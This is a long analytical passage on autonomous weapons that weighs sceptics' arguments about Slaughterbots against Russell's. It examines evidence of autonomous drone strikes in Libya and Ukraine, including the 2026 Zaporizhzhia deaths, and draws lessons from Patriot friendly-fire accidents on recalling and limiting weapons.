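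### Whether narrow tasks would solve the problem

Most of these errors require a weapon that targets people, or things that civilians also use, in places where civilians live. An army can avoid these conditions by restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and by limiting the area, time and number of strikes. The ICRC points out that a weapon triggered by the signature of a particular military submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured similar limits, because a tank doesn't surrender and its status as a military target doesn't depend on anyone's customs.

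These limits address much of the case against autonomous weapons, and the ICRC wants to make them binding. Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would keep to them. In *Making the Case*, it says that defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, once argued that armies could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in the desert. Armies then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

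Missile interceptors are a more encouraging precedent, since armies have used them for decades mainly against missiles, but they aren't much use for anything else. A drone that can find a truck in the desert can also look for one in a town, and a commander who is losing the town will want to use it there.

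## The case that these fears are overstated

Some well-informed sceptics expect autonomous weapons to cause accidents but doubt they will cause anything like a genocide. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on these weapons. A month after the film *Slaughterbots* premiered, he published *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which called the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban.

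In a 2017 WKAR radio interview, *The Challenges Of Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre said that all the technology needed for a small drone to find a particular person by face recognition and attack them already existed, though nobody had yet combined it with the autonomy to target people. He disagrees with Russell mostly about how governments, armies and terrorists would behave once they could build such a drone.

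### The four assumptions in *Slaughterbots*

Scharre argued that the film makes four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences against the drones exist.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

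He called these "questionable, at best," and at worst "completely fanciful". If each had a 50 percent chance of being true and were independent of the others, all four would hold only one time in sixteen. But they aren't independent, since a government that makes millions of drones will find it harder to keep track of them. And a government that wanted to massacre its own citizens wouldn't need terrorists.

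Russell and three colleagues, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, answered Scharre in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints parts of their reply. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production. They also disputed what they took to be Scharre's claim that armies couldn't easily turn such drones on civilians. They are surely right, because a weapon that kills soldiers also kills civilians. But the Switchblade of 2018 needed a working radio link and wasn't built for massacres.

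The war in Ukraine has since settled part of this dispute. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that tens of thousands of drones were in use on the front lines, mostly under remote control. Governments will evidently mass-produce small lethal drones, but they have done so to fight other armies. The war makes the film's first assumption more plausible than it seemed in 2017, but does not confirm it.

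Scharre was most scornful of the idea that the drones in the film could not be stopped. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that chicken wire could defeat these drones. Russell and his colleagues replied that Britain had every reason to find a defence against German bombing during the Blitz, yet by their figures its countermeasures were no more than 1.5 percent effective after 40,000 bomber sorties. Scharre is right that the film's unstoppable drone is fiction, but people would have to put up chicken wire before an attack for it to protect them.

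Scharre thought terrorist groups were unlikely to get enough drones, or good enough ones, to deserve the label "weapons of mass destruction". He distinguished homemade weapons from military ones, and thought nothing could stop people from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he described an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, and another on an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. He expected such attacks to grow larger and more autonomous, and eventually to involve swarms.

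Russell's side answered that Islamic State's estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015 could probably have bought millions of such weapons, if they had been on the black market. Scharre doubted that they would be available there. Russell's side also argued that autonomy would solve terrorists' coordination problem, because a small group could attack on a scale that had previously required an army. Autonomy would help such a group fly thousands of drones, but not hide them from the police.

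### Whether autonomy creates a new problem

Leveringhaus, the political theorist who doubts that small drones belong with weapons of mass destruction, also questions whether autonomous weapons pose a special problem. In his comments for the University of Surrey, he argues that people can use any weapon to kill illegally and indiscriminately. He asks how autonomous weapons differ from the automated weapons that armies already use legally, since both let an army attack from a distance without an operator directly supervising. He adds that soldiers deserve protection too, and that AI could help provide it.

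Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, makes this argument from history. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One of his examples is a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. He also describes missiles that home in on enemy radar, which he classes as semi-autonomous. A pilot fires one at a radar he believes is a legitimate target, and after that nobody supervises it, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. Armies have accepted this for decades and generally consider such missiles a great improvement on the area bombing of the Second World War.

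Horowitz and Kahn's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, traces the history further back, to 1916, when an American inventor built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same principle would guide torpedoes to their targets. They complain that people arguing about "autonomous weapons" may be picturing anything from a cruise missile to the Terminator, and they think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is.

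The history of older autonomous weapons is good evidence that autonomy alone is no reason to panic. It is much weaker evidence about drones that target people, because the older weapons mostly attacked missiles, radars and ships. A radar-seeking missile can hit a school by accident, but nobody could use one to single out and kill all the men in a village.

Leveringhaus also doesn't address how many willing people a massacre with rifles requires. Scharre conceded to 80,000 Hours that dictatorships have fallen because troops refused to fire on protesters, and that autonomous weapons could take away people's ability to refuse, but he isn't sure how large the effect would be. Autonomy adds a special problem only if soldiers refuse often enough to matter.

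### How slowly armies change

In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott, of De Montfort University in Britain, objected that Russell's 2021 BBC Reith Lecture on AI in warfare would leave listeners thinking killer robots were the only military use of AI. Scott expects armies to use AI mostly for supply and information, where they need a lot of help. By the count he cites, combat troops in the Iraq war in 2005 made up only 11 percent of the US Army's total strength. He thought driverless supply trucks were much likelier in the near to medium term than swarms of killer drones, partly because a robot that breaks down at a base has mechanics nearby and isn't under fire.

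He also argued that large hierarchical organisations adopt technology gradually, and that law and slow purchasing procedures restrain Western armies further. Scharre gives an example of habit slowing adoption. US Air Force drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in something like a cockpit on the ground. The US Army never cared much about pilots as a class, so it calls people in the same job operators, and it automated take-off and landing sooner.

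The evidence since then is mixed. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and still counts eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants. But funding has grown greatly. Scharre cites a Bloomberg estimate from a few years ago that AI made up about 1 percent of the US defence budget, and says that this was plainly no arms race. For 2027, according to an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad, the Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its new autonomous warfare group alone, nearly 4 percent of the proposed $1.5 trillion budget. The two figures measure different things, and a funding request doesn't guarantee working weapons, but it would be hard to call autonomous warfare a low priority.

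Scott conceded that hostile states and terrorists would probably be less careful than Western armies. This weakens his argument considerably, because hostile states and terrorists are the people Russell worries about most. Slow adoption is also a weaker argument against the danger of attacks on undefended towns, which take far less practice than the years an army needs to combine swarms with its infantry and artillery against a capable enemy.

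### Whether machines could spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so engineers could program it to hold its fire when it is unsure, even when a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin judges these machines against human soldiers, some of whom commit war crimes, and doesn't expect them to behave perfectly.

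Scharre calls the general case for using AI to spare civilians "super strong". People kill many civilians through crimes, accidents and imprecise weapons, and he thinks AI could reduce deaths from all three, much as self-driving cars should reduce road deaths. His main evidence is the history of precision-guided bombs. In the Second World War, air forces devastated whole cities in Germany and Japan, sometimes because they couldn't hit a single factory. Guided bombs made much smaller attacks possible, and the public came to expect fewer civilian deaths. Eventually some Americans expected drone strikes to kill no civilians.

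But guided bombs made it easier to hit targets that people had already chosen. An autonomous weapon also has to choose the targets, and better aim doesn't help if it has chosen a farmer. Scharre himself thinks that, given enough pictures, software could become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake in a dark alley, but he considers it far harder to judge whether the man holding the rifle is an enemy.

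The American and British claim that automated target identification would protect civilians is narrower than Arkin's. Russell says it would require software that recognises legitimate targets better than people do. He thinks this was probably impossible in 2015, though he accepts that the technology has advanced since. His main objection is that armies may not use autonomous weapons as they use drones now. For example, if they launch ten times as many attacks, and each is half as likely to kill a civilian by mistake, they will still kill five times as many civilians.

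Arkin's argument for military robots has the same weakness. Engineers can program a robot to hold its fire, but they can just as easily program it to shoot at anything that moves, and it will feel neither fear nor pity. So the argument works best for an army that already tries to spare civilians but often fails to, and Scharre accepts this condition.

### Why commanders want weapons that work

Sceptics argue that even without concern for civilians, militaries have selfish reasons to avoid indiscriminate weapons. A commander who launches a weapon that can't tell targets apart may kill his own soldiers, and a drone that blows up a bus can't then be used against a tank. Horowitz says that nobody wants weapons to work more than the military does, because its people's lives depend on them. On this view, unreliable weapons will fail their tests or go unused.

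Armies' self-interest is a strong reason to doubt that they would carelessly release machines they don't understand, but it hasn't prevented every accident. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which have an automated mode, attacked friendly forces. Competition can also make a bad weapon look attractive. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made worse but faster decisions.

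A commander's self-interest also protects friendly troops much better than it protects civilians. From the commander's point of view, a drone works if it never attacks friendly vehicles and destroys most of the enemy's trucks, even if it sometimes hits a farmer's. Russell says that a weapon that succeeds 80 percent of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards, and that an army worried about failure could send three. The cheaper the drones, the less it matters to the army if one is wasted.

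Political leaders may not act on the military's interest in reliable weapons. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants faster adoption of AI and "maximum lethality", and has mocked "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Experts told Rolling Stone, in *Das Militär setzt verstärkt auf KI. Das gefährdet Zivilisten*, that he had also cut back operational testing and closed centres for reducing civilian harm. One of them, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, agreed with the sceptics that testing protects the soldiers who use the weapons, but complained that the Pentagon is ignoring this.

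Commanders' self-interest in having reliable weapons is a reason to expect fewer accidental killings of civilians. It is no reason to expect fewer deliberate ones, because a government that intends a massacre also wants drones that reliably kill the people they are sent to kill.

### How the sceptics' forecasts have held up

The Russian ambassador's claim to Russell in November 2017 that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away has held up worst of these arguments. A Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu, an attack drone about the size of a dinner plate, earlier that year. If the ambassador meant only the tiny drones in the film, he could still be right about when armies will field them. But Scharre, who criticized the film, said within weeks that the component technology already existed.

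Sceptics weren't the only people to overestimate how far off autonomous weapons were. Around 2015, by Russell's account, Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that the weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. His robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops", and the British defence ministry thought some autonomy was probably achievable already.

Scott called the danger "currently non-existent" and saw no desire for such weapons among the British military people he talked to. The first claim was doubtful even then, since he himself mentioned the Kargu's use in Libya. Scharre's forecast about armed groups has been much more accurate. These groups have kept using drones, and none is known to have carried out an attack on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

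His newer forecasts, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, are cautious. He expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, but not large-scale adoption by armies. Small swarms might join military operations in 15 to 20 years, perhaps to scout an area or strike targets that people had approved. Wars too fast for people to manage might come in 30 or 40 years. He worries about accidents and escalation, but says that swarms are "not really the scary stuff" compared with AI-designed biological weapons.

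Scharre's timetable may be too slow. The US Army was already flying a drone swarm in an exercise at Fort Bragg in September 2026, though an exercise is far from routine use in war. Scharre says the pace of AI keeps surprising him, and that things he would once have predicted for 2040 are happening now. He recalls that when drone swarms came up 15 years ago, people told him he had watched too many *Terminator* films.

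## What drones already decide for themselves in war

Scharre's forecasts are hard to check because the public record of autonomous attacks is poor. Video of a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a computer picked the truck, and the explosion often destroys the computer. Most claims about autonomous attacks therefore rest on inferences from wreckage or on the word of people who make or command the weapons.

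### Libya, 2020

Accounts of autonomous weapons often begin with the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that supposedly hunted down soldiers in Libya in 2020. The claim comes from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). In March 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli went on the offensive, with Turkish support, against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, the commander who had been attacking the city. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

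The passage doesn't show that a Kargu-2 killed anyone by itself. Because of the word "or", ordinary remotely piloted aircraft could have carried out any of the attacks. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd way to describe an attack by a weapon with no operator. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the panel gives no separate source for it in that paragraph. According to KPBS (2021), people can operate the Kargu-2 manually or autonomously, so even proof that one hit a convoy wouldn't show whether an operator or the drone chose the target. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the panel doesn't say for certain that such systems killed people.

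The manufacturer, STM, later denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities when it was looking for buyers, and to play them down once the drone had turned up in an embargoed country. The panel's account is decent evidence that a drone with some capacity for autonomous attack had reached a battlefield by 2020, but not that anyone used that capacity.

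### What terminal guidance does in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, most of it about terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target to a person. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the usual equipment as a small module added to an ordinary drone. The module's software steers the drone and helps the operator recognise objects.

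Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes a strike near the village of Borysivka. A Ukrainian pilot had twice sent ordinary drones at a Russian drone team hiding in abandoned warehouses, but Russian jamming stopped both. Another pilot, who goes by Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance made by a company led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Once the crew had selected the target, Lipa pressed a button and the software took over. The crew lost contact as the drone approached, but the drone kept going, hit the building and exploded. Footage from another drone showed the hit but not whether anyone inside was hurt.

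The best-known figures on the benefits of autonomous navigation come from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that it raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A strike could then take one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

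These numbers are rough. Bondar based the report on dozens of interviews, many of them with Ukrainian officials and companies that sell the technology. She also describes the improvement as three- to four-fold, which would mean that about 20 percent of the older drones succeeded, but needing eight or nine drones per target implies a rate closer to 12 percent. Even the smallest of these improvements would matter a great deal to an army. The figures measure only how often a drone reaches a target that somebody has already picked, within what Ukrainian forces consider a "reasonable radius".

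The software also controls only the last 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Few drones had it at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

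It's unclear whether Ukraine reached that goal. The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that June. In May 2026 the New York Times reporter Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, still described AI in Ukrainian weapons as in its infancy. By October, dozens of Ukrainian units were using one company's AI-powered drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Terminal guidance has clearly spread, but most of these drones still seem to attack targets that a person has selected.

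### The 2025 finding that full autonomy was absent

In a report CSIS released on 6 March 2025, Bondar concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the AI wasn't good enough. People still decided whether to attack and could override the software. She told the journalist Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that armies there weren't using "killer robots", at least not yet.

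This finding is now well over a year old, and it used a demanding definition of autonomy, which Bondar took to mean the ability to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone that can recognise only one kind of fuel tank falls far short of that, but it is still an autonomous weapon if it finds and attacks a tank by itself. A few crude autonomous weapons could therefore have been in use even if no machine on the battlefield met Bondar's standard. Bondar leaves room for this, because she writes that Ukrainian systems "typically" do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking targets.

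### Ukraine's autonomous attacks

One possible exception became public on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described a test held around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input into the final decision. The developers called this "Terminator mode". The article calls the drones a swarm but doesn't describe any coordination between them.

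Nobody is known to have watched the drones attack. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the testers sent piloted drones to check the results, found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The testers may well be right, but soldiers near Chasiv Yar also died in many other ways. The published accounts leave out how many drones missed or attacked non-military targets. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

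The Ukrainian government hasn't officially confirmed the test. The closest to a confirmation came from Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026 and had lost the post by late August. He told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

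Fedorov's statement is the strongest evidence so far that autonomous drones have killed people in this war. He was already a minister in 2024, running the government's digital policy and dealing with technology companies on its behalf, so he was in a position to know. But he may have been talking about the same test as Kokhanovskyy rather than a second one. He is also an enthusiast for autonomous weapons, and told Kramer that they are "the new nuclear weapons" and that countries which have them will be protected. He has published no footage or records that would let outsiders check his claim.

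Even if the claim is true, the killings may have been legal, since soldiers at the front are normally lawful targets. But nobody has released evidence that the software could have recognised a wounded or surrendering soldier.

In an interview at the end of July 2026, Fedorov said that Ukraine had in recent months tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said that no civilians had died, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. Officially, Ukraine still doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The government can maintain this position as long as it regards such attacks as tests, but a test with live explosives poses much the same danger to people on the ground as ordinary use.

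### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented deaths linked to an autonomous weapon in Ukraine are those of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators had sent a Molniya, a small mass-produced drone that looks like a toy aeroplane, towards a particular petrol station in the city, which lies about 14 kilometres from the front. The drone flew in a group of about six. On arrival, its software was apparently supposed to find a target there, most likely propane tanks.

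Before reaching the tanks, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. According to the news site The Insider, the blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, through a New York Times article of 24 August. Later reports mostly repeat that article, so they don't add independent support. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but its investigators also had physical evidence, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes in some detail.

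The wreckage of Molniyas from this attack and others had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Officials said that none of the drones in the group had transmitted radio signals, so it is very unlikely that a person was flying the drone by radio. But it could have been following a fixed route to fixed coordinates, as autopilots have done for decades, rather than choosing its own target.

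According to Antena 3, the New York Times answers this objection by saying that a drone on a fixed route wouldn't need the small Nvidia computer that investigators found inside this one. This answer isn't very convincing, because the computer's memory also held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the view from its camera to stay on course. A drone might carry such a computer just to find its way. The same product has turned up in several other types of Russian weapon, and that alone doesn't make all of them autonomous.

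The code is better evidence. The Russians hadn't encrypted the computer, so the investigators could read its software, which they said showed the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Software needs such a list to select targets, but not to follow a route. New York Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made the computers. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article, and nobody could have seen that drone attack a propane tank, because it hit a wall first. It could probably choose its own aim point, and it may or may not have done so before it crashed.

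Bondar, who had found no full autonomy in Ukraine the year before, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting causing civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026) also calls the drone fully autonomous in the headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. But Russian operators chose the city and the petrol station, and developers chose the kinds of objects the software would look for. If we count the petrol station as the target, the software only picked which part of it to hit, which is close to terminal guidance. If we count a propane tank as the target, no person had selected it and the drone was an autonomous weapon. The second description fits the definition better, but the case is borderline.

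The three people died because the drone failed to get past a building. Its software was probably searching for an object, and it doesn't seem to have mistaken them for anything. A drone on a fixed route could have hit the same wall, and so could a human pilot, though a pilot with a working video link might have steered around it. The deaths are therefore poor evidence that recognition software confuses civilians with soldiers, and they don't show a drone selecting people as targets.

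Aiming only at objects can still endanger civilians. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have attacked propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which could have killed more than three people. Local air-defence officials said that Russia had aimed its autonomous test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, and that the reason was unclear. Human planners still sent explosives to places where civilians were likely to be.

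### Why jamming leads to autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate of several reasons for both armies to let drones do more on their own. Terminal guidance keeps a drone on course if its radio link is jammed near the target, but an enemy can also jam satellite navigation, and then the drone can't determine its location. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is why Russia's V2U attack drone compares its camera images with stored pictures of the ground, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

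Neither solution requires software to select a target. Armies come under pressure to let it do so when the operator loses the video feed before finding anything to attack. The military expert Roman Svitan told Komersant Ukrainian that this happens because of jamming and at long range, where the radio horizon cuts off the signal. The army can then use fixed coordinates or let the software look for a target.

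Svitan describes "Terminator" as software that takes over when the drone loses communication, whereas Kokhanovskyy describes drones that cut their own links. If Svitan is right, defenders who jam a drone could turn a weapon under human control into one that picks its own targets. They would still have good reason to jam it, because most drones can't pick their own targets. But as more drones gain that ability, jamming will protect fewer people, and civilians nearby could be worse off than if the pilot had kept the link.

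Some pilots avoid jamming without autonomy by controlling their drones through fibre-optic cable, spools of which Kramer saw at a Ukrainian arms exhibition in 2026. But a cable has a fixed length and can snag or break, and every drone flown this way still needs a pilot. Pilots are scarce in an outnumbered army, and they have become prime targets. Bondar found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to replace soldiers in combat with unmanned systems, so it would probably still want autonomy even if jamming were no longer a problem.

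### What the drones look for, and who chooses where

Most known attempts at autonomous attack have used narrow target profiles. The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently targeting propane tanks, and Ukraine's tests in Crimea targeted fuel depots and military equipment. Digi24 mentions a Ukrainian company whose software finds static targets such as an oil tank. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that Ukrainian AI mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers.

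There are practical reasons for this. Bondar reported that the software had trouble following camouflaged or fast-moving targets, but a fuel tank is large and in plain view. Ukrainian companies also tend to train small models on small sets of pictures so that the models can run on cheap chips. Such models are better suited to recognising a few kinds of object than to judging a complicated scene.

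The restriction to objects may not last. The Chasiv Yar drones reportedly attacked any target they found in their area, including soldiers. Ukraine has a library of more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos, some of which show how people run or hide as a drone closes in. In 2026, it began letting companies from allied countries train AI models on its data. Engineers could use such footage to teach a drone to recognise people.

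In the cases with enough detail to tell, people also chose where the drones would search. They sent the Chasiv Yar drones to a set area at the front and the Molniya to one petrol station. There is no good evidence that any army has released drones to roam a city and pick out people. One case involved ten drones and the other about six, far fewer than the million in Russell's container. Choosing the area limits the harm only if the people choosing it want to spare civilians, and the planners of the Zaporizhzhia attack evidently didn't make that a priority.

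Public evidence from the Middle East points more to decision-support systems, such as the software Israel has used to list targets in Gaza. In the war with Iran, according to Small Wars Journal, AI assisted American targeting while a human made the final decision. That account describes how American forces are supposed to work, so we can't tell from it how carefully anyone checked the software's proposals.

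Ukrainian leaders expect drones to make more decisions themselves soon. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, NPR reported. In NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*, former minister Fedorov called autonomous attack the next stage of the war and said drones cause about 95 percent of Russian front-line losses. Both men have an interest in making the change sound close, because Zelenskyy wants the world to act and Fedorov wants the weapons. But armies wouldn't need a new fleet to make the change. According to Small Wars Journal, software updates can spread autonomous targeting quickly across units, so a drone that needs a person to pick its target one week may not need one the next, with no visible difference in the drone.

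## Whether an autonomous drone attack can be stopped

When a software update lets a drone pick its own targets, there is no longer a pilot who can turn it away at the last second. Stopping an attack then depends on whether the people who launched the drone can still communicate with it, whether its software does what they intended, and what people on the ground can do to protect themselves.

### Calling a drone back

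Crews sometimes abandon attacks they have already started. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E was using a guided weapon's camera to steer it towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With about three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre (2016) retells the story in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* to show that an army gives up this chance to call off an attack when nobody watches the weapon on its way.

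Scharre's central idea is damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on how much explosive the weapon carries, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the failure and act. Because copies of a weapon usually share faults, he adds up the damage potential of every copy in use at once. He assumes that the weapon works well under normal conditions, so good test results don't refute his argument.

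Suppose an army launches a thousand single-use drones to hunt supply trucks, and a software fault makes them attack delivery vans instead. If each drone is equally likely to find a van at any moment in the next 50 minutes, together they would hit about 20 vans a minute. The total would be about 20 times the number of minutes before something stops them.

| What ends the attack | One drone | 1,000 drones with the same fault |
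|---|---|---|
| Operators notice and recall the drones after 5 minutes | 10% chance of hitting a van | About 100 vans |
| Batteries run out after 25 minutes | 50% chance of hitting a van | About 500 vans |
| Nothing, until every drone has attacked | One van | 1,000 vans |

Recall after five minutes would spare at most one van in the first case and about 900 in the second.

A shared fault is also harder to detect in advance. If each of the thousand drones had an independent 1-in-100 chance of going wrong, every launch would hit about ten vans, and almost never more than 25. The army would soon notice. If instead all the drones shared a fault that appeared only in snow, and it snowed on one launch in a hundred, the long-run average would still be ten vans per launch, but 99 launches in a hundred would hit none and the other would hit a thousand. By the time it snowed, the army might have seen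 dozens of harmless launches and come to trust its drones. It could limit the damage by sending 50 drones at a time and checking the results before sending more, though this would give the enemy time to react.

A drone can't be recalled if it has no way to receive the order. The Molniyas that Ukrainian investigators examined had no antennas for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have called them back. Designers have reasons to leave out a communications link, since an enemy can jam it, hack it, or locate the drone from its transmissions. A drone could receive an abort order without transmitting, although an enemy might block or fake the order. Scharre thinks it would be strange to remove the link purely for fear of hackers, because they can also get malicious software into a weapon during maintenance, and without a link its owner couldn't take back control.

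An army must also decide in advance what a drone should do when it loses contact. Scharre calls a drone "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets that people have already approved, and "fail-deadly" if it keeps choosing new ones. A drone that may fire back in self-defense but not seek out targets falls between the two. This decision probably matters more than the quality of the radio, because many drones will lose contact in a war against a capable enemy.

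Even when nobody can intervene, a drone's flight time and ammunition limit the harm it can do. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. If both had a fault that made them attack the wrong radars, the Harpy would be much more likely to find one. Each can hit only one target, but a reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

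Small quadcopters usually stay in the air for well under an hour, and no software fault can make the battery last longer. A timer that disarms the drone is nearly as dependable a limit. Area limits are weaker because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it has drifted out. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

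All of these measures work only if the launching side wants to stop the attack, so they would not help the people in the vans if the army had meant to hit them.

### Patriot, the *Vincennes* and the South African gun

Armies automated air defence long before they automated attack drones, because missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Air-defence accidents are therefore the best available record of what goes wrong when people operate automated weapons.

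During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, which the Patriot's software classified as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have revealed the mistake, but it failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Scharre writes that the battery could not fire without human approval, and that the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the launch. Both airmen died. Army investigators later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

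Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any battery fired. On 2 April a radar showed an incoming missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so any launcher that became ready could fire automatically, and one did. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, suggests that the officer either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

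A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned in the early 1990s against relying on the automatic mode, which the Army had come to trust after using it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

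Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar without killing anyone. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, includes this episode and so counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. Scharre and Hawley count two in 11, or 18 percent.

The system was more reliable than these rates suggest. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near 60 Patriot batteries, and a Pentagon review put the possible encounters between them in the millions. But an error that is very rare per encounter can still kill people regularly. If a weapon wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 encounters, two million encounters will produce about 200 wrong attacks. An official who hears that the weapon is 99.99 percent safe may not realize this.

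In both shootdowns, the machine made the first error and people failed to catch it. Scharre still argues that people limited the damage, because they halted the batteries before the same faults could bring down more aircraft. He seems right about the Tornado fault, since Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training and would probably have done it again. But the second shootdown happened despite a new human safeguard, because an officer misunderstood how it worked. In C-RAM, a later American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells, the computer blocks shots near friendly aircraft, and a person confirms each target before the system fires.

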